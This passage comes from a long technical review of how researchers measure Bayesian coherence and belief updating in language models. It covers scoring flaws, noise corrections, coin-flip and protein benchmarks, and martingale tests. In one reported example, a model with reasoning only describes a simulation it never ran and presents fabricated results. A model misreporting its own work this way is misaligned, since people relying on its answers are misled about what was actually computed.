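| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

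Across all the models tested, BCC correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It rose with size within every family, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. It also correlated significantly with four of six capability benchmarks. Every slope was well below 1, and even the best models updated, on average, less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied.

More training had a less clear effect. The developers of Pythia released copies of its models from different points in training, and Imran and colleagues tested four sizes at several of these points. BCC tended to rise with the number of training steps, but not significantly.

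In their conference poster, Imran and colleagues write that these results are hard to reconcile with the view of language models as "stochastic parrots", which only imitate patterns in text, and that larger models seem to form more coherent models of the world. To support such a strong conclusion, they would have to rule out several simpler explanations.

### The squared-error score gave the opposite result

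An earlier version of the study used a different score and reached the opposite conclusion. According to a co-author's summary of that version, Imran and colleagues found that the Bayesian Coherence Error (BCE), the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates, increased with model size. They suggested at the time that models might have trouble reversing the order of a statement, or that pretraining might teach heuristics instead of consistent probabilities.

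They later found a flaw in the test, which is that a model that gives every token the same probability gets a perfect score. The evidence is equally probable under both classes, so the expected update is log 1, or zero. If the two class names have the same number of tokens, their odds are 1:1 before and after the evidence. The observed update is then also zero, which makes the BCE zero. BCC is undefined for this model because a correlation can't be computed when the updates don't vary.

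The flaw also affects real models, since BCE favours any model that makes small updates. A model that should update by 0.4 but updates by 0.2 makes half the required update and has a squared error of 0.04. A model that should update by 2 but updates by 1.5 makes three quarters of the required update, yet its squared error is larger, at 0.25.

This probably explains the conflict between the two versions. If both kinds of update average about zero, we can work out the squared error as a share of the variance of the expected updates from the published figures:

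relative error = 1 + (slope / BCC)² − 2 × slope

The relative error falls as model size increases, from 0.56 to 0.46 for the Qwen models and from 0.84 to 0.65 for the GPT-2 models. It also falls in the other three families. If the absolute error rose while the relative error fell, the larger models must have made larger updates.

The case against BCE is sound, but the researchers switched scores after the first one had contradicted their hypothesis, so a replication on new items, with the score chosen in advance, would be especially valuable. The researchers also suggest that a similar flaw may explain why Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in 2023.

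### Noise can lower the score of a perfect updater

Suppose a model's underlying beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the probabilities we read from it are noisy. In each case there is a true update. The expected update equals the true update plus some noise, and the observed update equals the true update plus some other, independent noise. If the true updates have a variance of 1 across cases and each kind of noise has a variance of v, then

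BCC = slope = 1 / (1 + v)

Both are 0.5 when the noise variance is 1 and 0.8 when it is 0.25. A smaller model could therefore score 0.5 and a larger one 0.8 even though both models handle evidence perfectly. Under the same assumptions, a fall in noise variance from 0.50 to 0.35 would be enough to produce the rise from 0.667 to 0.743 between the two Qwen models.

"Noise" here means the arbitrary effect of wording, such as how naturally a particular name follows "My favourite author is". It doesn't come from random sampling, because Imran and colleagues read token probabilities directly, and the same prompt gives essentially the same probabilities each time.

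Extra knowledge can raise the BCC just as less noise does. If the true updates have a variance of s and the noise has a variance of v, the BCC is s / (s + v). Suppose v is 0.25 for two models. A model with little knowledge of novelists will assign most evidence about the same probability under each of them, so its true updates might have a variance of only 0.25, which gives a BCC of 0.5. A model with more knowledge might have true updates with a variance of 1, which gives a BCC of 0.8. The second model scores higher because it has more knowledge of novelists, even though it is no better at combining a prior with a likelihood.

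Noise also pulls the slope below 1, so the low slopes don't by themselves show that models underreact to evidence. But noise of this kind can't fully explain the low slopes for eight of the ten models in the table, all except the two smallest. If noise were the only problem, swapping the axes and predicting the expected updates from the observed ones would also give a slope below 1. For these eight models, the swapped slope is above 1. It equals BCC² divided by the original slope, which for the larger Qwen model is 0.743² / 0.482, or 1.15. Even allowing for any amount of independent noise, that model's updates are at most about 87% as large as its likelihoods imply.

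Imran and colleagues don't know why the models underreact. They found that the slope was lower for less probable evidence, and they suspect the underreaction is related to the evidence being much less probable than the class names. A long phrase has a low probability because its probability is the product of many token probabilities, and errors in those can accumulate. This would make the expected updates noisier than the observed ones, which lowers the slope further but can't raise the swapped slope above 1.

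### Are stronger models less noisy?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. One question asked for a probability, and the others asked for ratings or decisions, such as whether to accept a bet. The paper then fitted a statistical model in which all 16 answers depend on a single hidden number, which it interprets as the language model's degree of belief.

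In one test of how well a stated probability measures a model's belief, each rating or decision was predicted from the stated probability alone, then from all the other answers together. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance. For weak models, it gave much less. A coherence test that takes one report from each model therefore measures the weaker model's beliefs less reliably.

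Smolin and Wilder's findings make the noise explanation more plausible but don't confirm it for the study by Imran and colleagues. Smolin and Wilder tested models that follow instructions, measured fixed beliefs instead of updates, and used stated numbers instead of token probabilities. But noise should matter more for updates than for single reports. An update is the difference between two reports, so if their noise is independent and has equal variance, the update has twice the noise variance of a single report.

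In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured noise and incoherence separately in seven recent models. He tested the law of total probability, which, like Bayes' rule, must hold for any coherent set of probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a news source being careful. It assigns a claim a 90% probability of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. Its direct estimate for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call and measured the gap, in log odds, between the direct estimate and the calculated one.

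He repeated some questions in three wordings. If the gap changes with the wording, he counts the change as noise. The rest is persistent incoherence, which he estimates as

persistent incoherence² = average of (mean gap)² − noise variance / 3

where the mean gap for each question is the average over its three wordings. The subtraction is necessary because a three-wording average still contains a third of the noise variance.

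The noise ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap on a single wording, 0.26, even though Gemini's persistent incoherence was 0.28 and GLM's was only 0.11, with a 95% interval that included zero.

Noise did not explain every difference, however. Claude Opus 5.5 had less noise than the smaller Haiku (0.34 against 0.64), but it also had less persistent incoherence, which Potash estimated at 0.00 for Opus (interval 0 to 0.14) and 0.35 for Haiku (interval 0.15 to 0.48). So the stronger model's probabilities seem to fit together better even after correcting for noise, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

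Some reporting errors persist no matter how many times an evaluator repeats the question. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared two theories from the psychology of human judgment. Both assume that a person has coherent underlying probabilities but reports them imperfectly. In one, random noise affects the reports. In the other, the Bayesian Sampler, the person mentally draws a few samples and combines them with a prior, which pulls the reports towards 50%.

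Suppose a model reports every probability as 0.8 times its underlying value plus 0.1. Its underlying probabilities for some evidence are 30% under one hypothesis and 10% under another, so the likelihood ratio is 3. From even odds, it correctly moves to 75%. But it reports the likelihoods as 34% and 18%, a ratio of 1.9, and the posterior as 70%, which is odds of 2.3. The model seems to overreact to evidence although its underlying beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly. Averaging repeated reports wouldn't help, because each one has the same bias. Zhu and Griffiths found that reports from GPT-4 and the larger of two Llama 2 models were less variable and less drawn towards the middle than those from their smaller or older counterparts.

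### If less noise means more coherence

A defender of the original result could reply that less noise between prompts is itself greater coherence. Coherence is a property of the probabilities a model gives, not of hidden probabilities behind them. If a model puts the chance of rain at 60% under one wording and 75% under another that means the same thing, its probabilities contradict each other whatever the cause, and people who use the model have to act on them.

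This reply is correct, so the claim that larger models' outputs are more coherent still holds. But it doesn't support the further claim that larger models handle evidence better. The distinction matters in practice because averaging over several wordings can reduce noise. If the smaller model has a noise variance of 1 and a BCC of 0.5, and its noise is independent between wordings, averaging over four wordings reduces the variance to 0.25 and raises the BCC to 0.8. The smaller model then matches the larger one, but needs four times as many prompts. Averaging would not close the gap if the smaller model handled evidence badly.

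### Coherence from a better fit to text

A model might also become more coherent by learning the statistics of text more accurately, because any single joint distribution obeys Bayes' rule. Suppose a collection has 100 documents about Austen and 100 about Shakespeare, so the prior odds are 1:1. The word "social" appears in 30 of the Austen documents and 10 of the Shakespeare ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Of the 40 documents that contain the word, 30 are about Austen, so the posterior odds are 3:1 and the observed update equals the expected one. A table of word counts would get a BCC of 1 on such cases, although we would not normally say that it updates beliefs.

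A next-token model defines a single joint distribution over texts. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, show this by counting probabilities. With a vocabulary of two words, there are four possible two-word texts. Three numbers fix their probabilities, because all four must sum to 100%. A next-token model supplies exactly three numbers, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. These numbers can't conflict, even in an untrained model. Models that fill in missing words from the text on both sides supply more numbers than necessary, so theirs can conflict. For UL2-20B, one such model, two ways of reading the answer to a multiple-choice question disagreed 14% of the time.

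A next-token model does not automatically pass the test by Imran and colleagues, because the test uses sentences in two different orders. "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading social observers" and the same two sentences in reverse are different texts, and a joint distribution over texts can give them any two probabilities. The model passes only to the extent that it treats the two orders alike.

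Even a perfect model of text might fail the coherence test, because people choose the order in which they say things. Suppose that people who name their favourite author first choose Austen and Shakespeare equally often, and go on to mention social observers three times as often after Austen. The prior odds are 1:1 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the test expects posterior odds of 3:1. But among people who begin with social observers, perhaps only 60 name Austen for every 40 who name Shakespeare, because some are about to contrast the two. The posterior odds are then 1.5:1, and a model that matched these frequencies exactly would fail the test. The linking words add another discrepancy, because "I prefer reading" may be more likely after one author than after the other, and the test leaves that probability out.

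So a better fit to text raises coherence only if the text itself is fairly consistent across orders. Experiments on word order suggest that size alone doesn't guarantee this consistency. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that a true probability distribution gives a text the same probability whether one predicts it forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on neuroscience papers, some reading the text forwards and others backwards. The forward and backward models' scores for the same texts correlated at 0.995 at every size, but the forward models fitted the text slightly better, and this gap widened with size. As with BCC and BCE, the correlation did not reflect the size of the gap. However, these were separate models trained in different orders, so a gap between them is not the same as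 an inconsistency within one model.

*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) tested consistency within a model by having it fill in two neighbouring missing words in both orders. The two orders gave systematically different joint probabilities for all 18 models on Wikipedia text and for 16 of them on news. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how consistency changes with model size, so it doesn't help settle that question.

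The flat trend over training steps is weak evidence against the text explanation. If that explanation were right, coherence should improve during training, because a model's fit to text does. But only four model sizes were available, and the trend was positive, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

### A more coherent update can be a worse one

A model can update coherently from wrong likelihoods, as in the earlier example of the two diseases. A less coherent update can then be more accurate. Suppose the true likelihood ratio for some evidence is 3, but a model estimates it at 9. Starting from even odds, a coherent update takes the model to 90%. A model that also estimates the ratio at 9 but moves only half as far in log odds ends at 75%, which is correct.

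This may happen in practice. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but updates that departed from Bayes' rule often led to better task performance. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' probabilities don't match the world well. So a slope below 1 could sometimes improve performance if a model's likelihood ratios are too extreme.

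Coherence and accuracy can still be correlated across models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. One model, for example, gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, so a bettor could profit by buying the separate bets and selling the combined one. The models' rankings on coherence and on Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

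That correlation makes incoherence a useful warning sign when outcomes aren't available, but it doesn't explain why coherence and accuracy are related. More knowledge, less noise or better handling of evidence could improve both. Brier scores also ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied by a factor of about 100, so a large difference in coherence may correspond to a small difference in accuracy.

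BCC can also measure agreement with an outside standard if the evaluator supplies the likelihoods. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with games in which a language model must infer something hidden, such as its opponent's type. They derived the expected update from a model of how each type plays, and the observed update from either the language model's stated beliefs or beliefs decoded from its internal activations. The decoded beliefs were initially closer to Bayes' rule than the stated ones, but their BCC fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the simplest game. A test with one piece of evidence per case, like Imran and colleagues', can't detect such a decline.

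### Controls for the next study

A study that wants to say more than "the larger model's outputs are more coherent" should begin by measuring the noise. The evaluator can write several paraphrases of each prompt, divide them into two sets and calculate every update twice. The correlation between the two versions is the reliability of that kind of update. If the noise is independent, the highest BCC a perfectly coherent model could be expected to get is

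noise ceiling = √(reliability of expected updates × reliability of observed updates)

If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the ceiling is 0.63. A model with a BCC of 0.55 would have reached 87% of its ceiling, a percentage the evaluator could compare between models. The paraphrases should vary the evidence and the history as well as the question. Potash changed only the opening of the question, for example from "What is the probability that" to "How likely is it that", so any effect of how he worded the evidence would count as persistent incoherence.

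Simulation can also show how much error noise alone could produce. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) tests whether models' estimates for small areas add up to their estimates for the larger areas that contain them. It adjusts each model's average answers until they add up exactly, then runs 1,000 simulations that add the model's own run-to-run noise back in and measure the resulting error. No simulation produced as much error as the real answers, so run-to-run noise alone doesn't explain it. Token probabilities don't vary between runs, so an evaluator would need to use the variation between paraphrases instead.

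Collecting the prior, likelihood and posterior in separate conversations, as the original study did, makes the test harder to pass. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that beliefs collected in different conversations often broke the rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the order of the questions substantially changed the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported.

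Baselines can show how much of the score could arise without reasoning. Imran and colleagues recommend testing untrained models with random parameters. Every model they tested had a BCC above zero, and they compare this with a random policy, but an untrained network might also score above zero, for example because some names share tokens with the evidence. A word-count baseline would be more demanding. The evaluator could count how often each name appears near the words of each piece of evidence in a large body of text, and use the counts to predict the model's observed updates. If the counts predict the updates as well as the model's own likelihoods do, a high BCC is not evidence of anything beyond word association.

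Shuffling the pairs of expected and observed updates tests whether the model's updates depend on the particular evidence. Suppose almost any statement about reading raises the odds of Austen against Shakespeare and is also more probable after Austen's name. The expected and observed updates would then be positively correlated even if the model's updates didn't depend on the content of the evidence. To check for this, the evaluator can keep the two classes fixed and match each expected update with the observed update for a different piece of evidence. Any correlation that remains comes from the classes, and subtracting the average update for each pair of classes before calculating the BCC would remove it.

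Changing a model's temperature can test a measure of coherence. A higher temperature makes the model's probabilities more even without adding knowledge, so a good measure shouldn't improve much. Doubling the temperature would roughly halve both kinds of update, which would cut the BCE to about a quarter but leave the BCC about the same. Imran and colleagues found that the BCC was the more stable of the two.

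Finally, treating all 6,460 cases as independent would make the uncertainty intervals much too narrow. A category with five classes has ten pairs, but the updates for four of them determine the other six. For example, if we know how far the odds moved for Austen against Shakespeare and for Shakespeare against Dickens, we can calculate the update for Austen against Dickens. With 20 pieces of evidence and three histories, such a category produces 600 cases from 240 separate comparisons, and even those are not fully independent because they share the same evidence and names.

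Andrews and Sarkar dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole dates instead of individual forecasts, since two stocks on the same day are likely to move together. Here, the evaluator can resample whole categories, using the same ones for both models each time. Ten categories are too few for precise intervals, so the evaluator should also report in how many of them the larger model is more coherent. If the two models were equally coherent and the categories independent, one of them would lead in at least nine of the ten only about 2% of the time.

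## Testing updates against known answers, outcomes and later beliefs

A model can pass a coherence test even if its likelihoods are badly wrong. To check whether its updates are correct, an evaluator can set a problem whose exact answer they can calculate, or compare the model's probabilities with what later happens. When neither is possible, they can test whether the model's earlier beliefs predict how its beliefs will change, which shouldn't happen if it uses all its information. None of these methods uses likelihoods from a second model.

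### Coins with a known answer

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and has to predict the next one. The coin's true chance of heads is 25%, 50% or 75%. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the chance of heads on the next flip as

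(1 + heads) / (2 + flips)

This is the mean of the posterior distribution over the coin's bias. It is 50% before any flips, 9/12 (75%) after 8 heads in 10 flips, and 26/102 (about 25%) after 25 heads in 100.

The models usually moved in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The larger models responded more strongly to the evidence but did not reliably track the correct answer.

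The wording of the question may explain some of the overshoot. Samanta and colleagues asked each model to predict the next flip, and used the probability of the token for heads as its estimate. If a model correctly estimates that the coin lands heads 75% of the time, its best prediction is heads every time, so it could reasonably put nearly all its probability on heads. Training that rewards correct answers would encourage this. Asking for a percentage instead would help show whether the larger models' beliefs were really too extreme.

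The smaller models' caution may also reflect their priors, because the prompt didn't state that every bias was equally likely. Suppose a model's prior favors nearly fair coins and carries as much weight as 10 heads and 10 tails. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the model should give heads a 60% chance, not the 75% that would be correct if every bias were equally likely. Gupta, Corona and colleagues also used biased coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, and attributed most of the deviations they found to poor priors. A prior of this strength matters much less after 100 flips, though, so it can't explain why a model would still stay near 50% for a heavily biased coin. Stating the prior in the prompt would remove the ambiguity.

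Even when the correct probability is known exactly, the way the evidence is split across messages can affect a model's score. Qwen 3B missed the correct probability by an average of 26.4 percentage points when each message contained one coin flip, 15.3 when each contained ten, and 18.2 when all the flips came in one message. The prompt gave the running totals of heads and tails in each case. Differences between the one-message and many-message formats shrank as models got larger, so a larger model may score better partly because it handles long conversations better.

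### Better inference without better predictions

Another BayesBench task requires the model to infer a hidden quantity before making a prediction. Samanta and colleagues used real film ratings to define four types of viewer, then replaced the film titles with labels such as "Item 14". Each model saw 50 ratings from one viewer, estimated the probability of each type, and predicted how that viewer would rate another film.

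The researchers compared these probabilities with the Bayesian ones using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. On their scale, 0 means the two sets of probabilities are identical and 100 means they don't overlap.

| | Distance for viewer type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B → 70B | 61.4 → 45.4 | 28.1 → 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B → 32B | 61.3 → 47.3 | 36.7 → 65.7 |

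The larger models' estimates were closer to the Bayesian probabilities for the viewer's type but further from those for the next rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer hidden structure without reliably using it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. They were given only each type's average rating for the films in the sequence, and nothing about how each type rated the film whose rating they had to predict. The Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of ratings, including those for that film. Even a model that identified the viewer's type with certainty would have had to guess how that type rated the film.

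All the models had this disadvantage, so it doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse, but overconfidence might. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. A model that gives every rating 20% has a distance of 30. A model that puts all its probability on four stars, the most likely rating, has a distance of 60. A small model that gives every rating the same probability can therefore score better than a larger one that correctly identifies the most likely rating but gives it too much probability.

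Samanta and colleagues also told each model which type it had found most likely, then asked for the rating again. This hint contained only the model's own inference, yet it improved some models' predictions. That is better evidence that the models weren't fully using what they had inferred, although the gains were modest and uneven.

### Invented proteins

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, cited earlier on coherence within a single dialogue, also tests models against exact answers. Its ProteinWorld task uses fictional classes of protein with randomly chosen properties. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class, the distribution of each property within each class, and the results of up to six experiments. The model then states a probability for each of eight classes. The model can't recall the answer, because each world is new, and it needs no outside knowledge of proteins.

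The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the correct probability of a class and q is the model's, then

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

The sum runs over all classes. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it becomes very large when a model rules out a class that is still possible.

A smaller example from the paper has four classes with equal priors. After one experiment, the correct probabilities were 96.7% for one class, 3.3% for another and almost zero for the rest, so the likelihood ratio between the top two was about 29. Gemma 4 31B gave those two classes 64.3% and 35.7% when it answered without reasoning first, as if the ratio were 1.8. When it reasoned first, it gave the correct probabilities.

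The full test showed the same pattern. None of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately. By the end, all five gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the more recent models had a KL divergence close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of tokens.

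The paper also uses 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The reference posterior comes from the model's own judgments of how well each answer fits each animal, so this is another test of coherence. Reasoning helped here too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the solver has to approximate them, for example by simulating many random proteins. The paper reports these probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Pro for one four-class example:

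| Class | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning only, the model described a simulation it could not run and reported made-up results. When told not to simulate, it approximated the answer by hand and wrongly excluded two classes. With a Python environment, it wrote and ran a correct simulation.

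Which of the two bad answers scores worse depends on the choice of distance. The made-up simulation has a KL divergence of about 1.1, while the answer with two zeros has one of about 4.9, even after the paper replaces zeros with one in a million. On BayesBench's total variation distance, the made-up simulation is worse, at about 59 compared with 42 for the answer with zeros. The paper prefers KL divergence because wrongly discarding a hypothesis is especially harmful in science. An evaluator with different priorities could reasonably choose total variation distance, but should do so before seeing the results.

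### Does running code count as better updating?

A claim that a model is useful depends on whether its final probabilities are right, however it gets them, because a scientist who gives a model a Python environment needs accurate probabilities.

The answer is less clear for a claim about how well the model handles evidence. In the hard example, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified simulation as a suitable method even without code. The Python environment let it carry out the calculation, so most of the gain came from better arithmetic. But to write the program, the model still had to work out how each result counted for or against each class, and a model that couldn't do this would have gained little from the same tool.

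A good ProteinWorld score also doesn't show that a model gives everyday evidence the right weight. The prompt states all the probabilities, so the update is a math problem. A doctor who describes an odd symptom doesn't supply its likelihood under every disease. And a model may not attempt a Bayesian calculation unless someone asks for a posterior.

Evaluators comparing models should give them the same tools and the same token budget, and report results with and without code execution. If a larger model's lead disappears when both models can run code, the lead probably came from better calculation. If it remains, reading how each model set up the problem may show why.

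### When departing from Bayes' rule helps

Outside artificial problems, the likelihood of the evidence is rarely known, so an evaluator usually can't calculate the correct posterior. The evaluator can still score the model's probabilities against outcomes. Chen and colleagues combined this approach with the information processing gap, which measures coherence by how far an update departs from Bayes' rule.

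The idea goes back to Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 compared the amount of information that goes into an update with the amount that comes out. The prior and the likelihoods are the input, and the posterior is part of the output. If q is the probability a model reports after the evidence, and p is the one that Bayes' rule gives from its own prior and likelihoods, Zellner's information loss is

gap = Σ q × log(q / p)

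The sum is over the hypotheses, and the gap is zero only when the model's output is exactly what Bayes' rule requires. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that this kind of loss measures coherence with the prior and likelihoods rather than closeness to the truth.

In the earlier example, the model estimates a likelihood ratio of 9 when the true ratio is 3. The coherent report of 90% has a gap of zero and the correct report of 75% has a gap of 0.09, but the correct report has the better expected Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.21.

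Chen and colleagues attribute the frequent advantage of non-Bayesian updates in their tests to wrong likelihoods like these. In ProteinWorld, which supplies the true likelihoods, departing from Bayes' rule made results worse.

A model's likelihoods can be wrong because they count the same information twice. Suppose two news reports each seem to have a likelihood ratio of 3, but both describe the same opinion poll. Multiplying the ratios gives 9, when the correct combined ratio is 3. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that exact updating needs each likelihood to take account of the earlier evidence, which a model's estimates may not do. It corrects for this by raising each likelihood to a power below 1. In this example, a power of 0.5 turns each ratio of 3 into about 1.73, and their product is then 3. A model that underreacted to each report would get the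 same benefit without an explicit correction.

An outcome score still doesn't isolate how well a model handles evidence, because it also depends on where the model started. Suppose an event happens, and before the evidence a weaker model gave it 50% and a stronger model 80%. Both then correctly multiply their odds by 3, reaching 75% and 92%. The stronger model has the better final score, with a squared error of 0.006 against 0.063, but the weaker model's squared error fell more, by 0.188 against 0.034. Neither comparison shows that the two models responded to the evidence identically. Giving both models the same prior would help, although the stronger one might still know more about what the evidence means.

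Changes in crowd forecasts offer a reference before the outcome is known. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares models' updates with shifts in aggregated human forecasts, on the grounds that these shifts reliably reflect rational revision even when the crowd's exact probabilities are biased. However, if a crowd moves from 40% to 55% on the day of a news story, its members may also have reacted to other news that the model hasn't seen. A model that interprets the story better than the crowd would also score worse for disagreeing with it.

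### Changes of mind that a model could have predicted

If someone gives an event a 60% chance today but expects to give it 70% tomorrow, they should raise their estimate now. A coherent reasoner's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it might hold later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They collected a model's beliefs before and after some reasoning on many questions, then fitted the regression

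update = slope × prior belief + constant + error

The slope is the Martingale Score. If a model's 80% beliefs rise by an average of two percentage points and its 20% beliefs fall by the same amount, the slope is 0.04/0.60, or about 0.07. A positive slope means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already believed, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means its beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, which researchers usually interpret as overreaction to new evidence.

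He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. When a model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. On the forecasting questions, slopes further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. The models updated through their own reasoning, without new outside evidence, so the results show that reasoning can strengthen a model's existing opinion but not how the models would react to a new fact.

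A model can score zero without updating well. A model whose probabilities never change scores zero, and so does one that raises every probability by five percentage points, because the regression's constant term absorbs that uniform shift.

A perfect Bayesian can also fail the test if its priors are overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to claims that are true 70% of the time, and 10% to claims that are true 30% of the time. It then receives a signal that is right 75% of the time, and updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Its 90% beliefs rise to 96% or fall to 75%. These changes would average zero if the 90% were accurate, but the signal is unfavourable more often than that prior implies, so the beliefs fall by about two points on average. Its 10% beliefs rise by the same amount, and the slope is about −0.05. The model appears to overreact, although only its priors are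 wrong. A more knowledgeable model with better-calibrated priors would score closer to zero without being any better at updating on the signal.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view and no outside evidence. The model's own answers contain no new information, so its average probabilities shouldn't change. For Llama 3.1 8B, these averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Extra training reduced the drift without lowering accuracy, which suggests that this form of coherence can improve without a general gain in capability.

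### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proposed a test that uses the size of belief changes. A reasoner who keeps changing its mind should, on average, be getting more certain. For a claim with probability b, they measure

movement = sum of (change in b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a belief of 50% is equally likely to move to 75% or 25%. Movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1875.

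Suppose a model's probability goes from 50% to 90% and back to 50%. Its movement is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but its uncertainty hasn't fallen. A Bayesian could do this on one question, if strong evidence for the claim happened to come before strong evidence against it. But if a model's average movement over many questions exceeds its average reduction in uncertainty, it is probably overreacting, and if the movement is smaller than the reduction, it is probably underreacting.

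The test can miss an overreaction to a single piece of evidence. If the correct update from 50% is to 75% or 25%, but a model always jumps to 90% or 10%, its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both 0.16. The excess appears only when later evidence makes the model move back, so the evaluator needs to follow beliefs over several steps. Like the Martingale Score, the test also gives a perfect result to a model that never moves, and an overconfident prior can look like overreaction.

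### How noise can look like overreaction

Both tests assume that the evaluator can observe a model's beliefs exactly, but reports of those beliefs are noisy. He and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o read each reasoning step and estimate the model's belief. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, so the estimates could still contain considerable error.

Suppose each report equals the true belief plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the noise variance is 0.01. Each change contains the noise of two reports, so each step adds 2 × 0.01, or 0.02, to average movement. Noise also lowers measured uncertainty slightly, but by the same amount at the beginning and the end, so the reduction in uncertainty stays the same. A perfect Bayesian therefore seems to move too much.

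The regression slope has a related problem. If a report of the prior belief happens to be too high, the next change will probably look like a fall. For a perfect Bayesian, the measured slope is

slope = −noise variance / (variance of true beliefs + noise variance)

If true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 across questions, this is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2, which is larger in magnitude than any average slope He and colleagues reported. Independent noise lowers the slope, so it can't explain their positive results, but the true entrenchment could be much greater than they measured. With this much noise, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.30.

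Noise can also create a false difference between models. Suppose a smaller model's reports have a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a larger model's have 0.05, and both models update perfectly. The smaller model's slope is −0.20 and the larger one's is −0.06. Excess movement is 0.02 a step for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger. The larger model seems more rational on both tests, but the only difference is that its reports are less noisy.

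Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, derived corrections for both tests. For the slope, they use the belief from one step earlier to predict the next change, because the noise in that report doesn't appear in the change:

corrected slope = covariance of next change and earlier belief / covariance of current and earlier beliefs

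To correct the movement measure, they estimated the noise from consecutive changes. A report that is too high makes one change too large and the next too small, so noise makes neighbouring changes negatively correlated. They tested both corrections on a simulated Bayesian with noisy reports. The corrections moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001, and both corrected intervals included zero.

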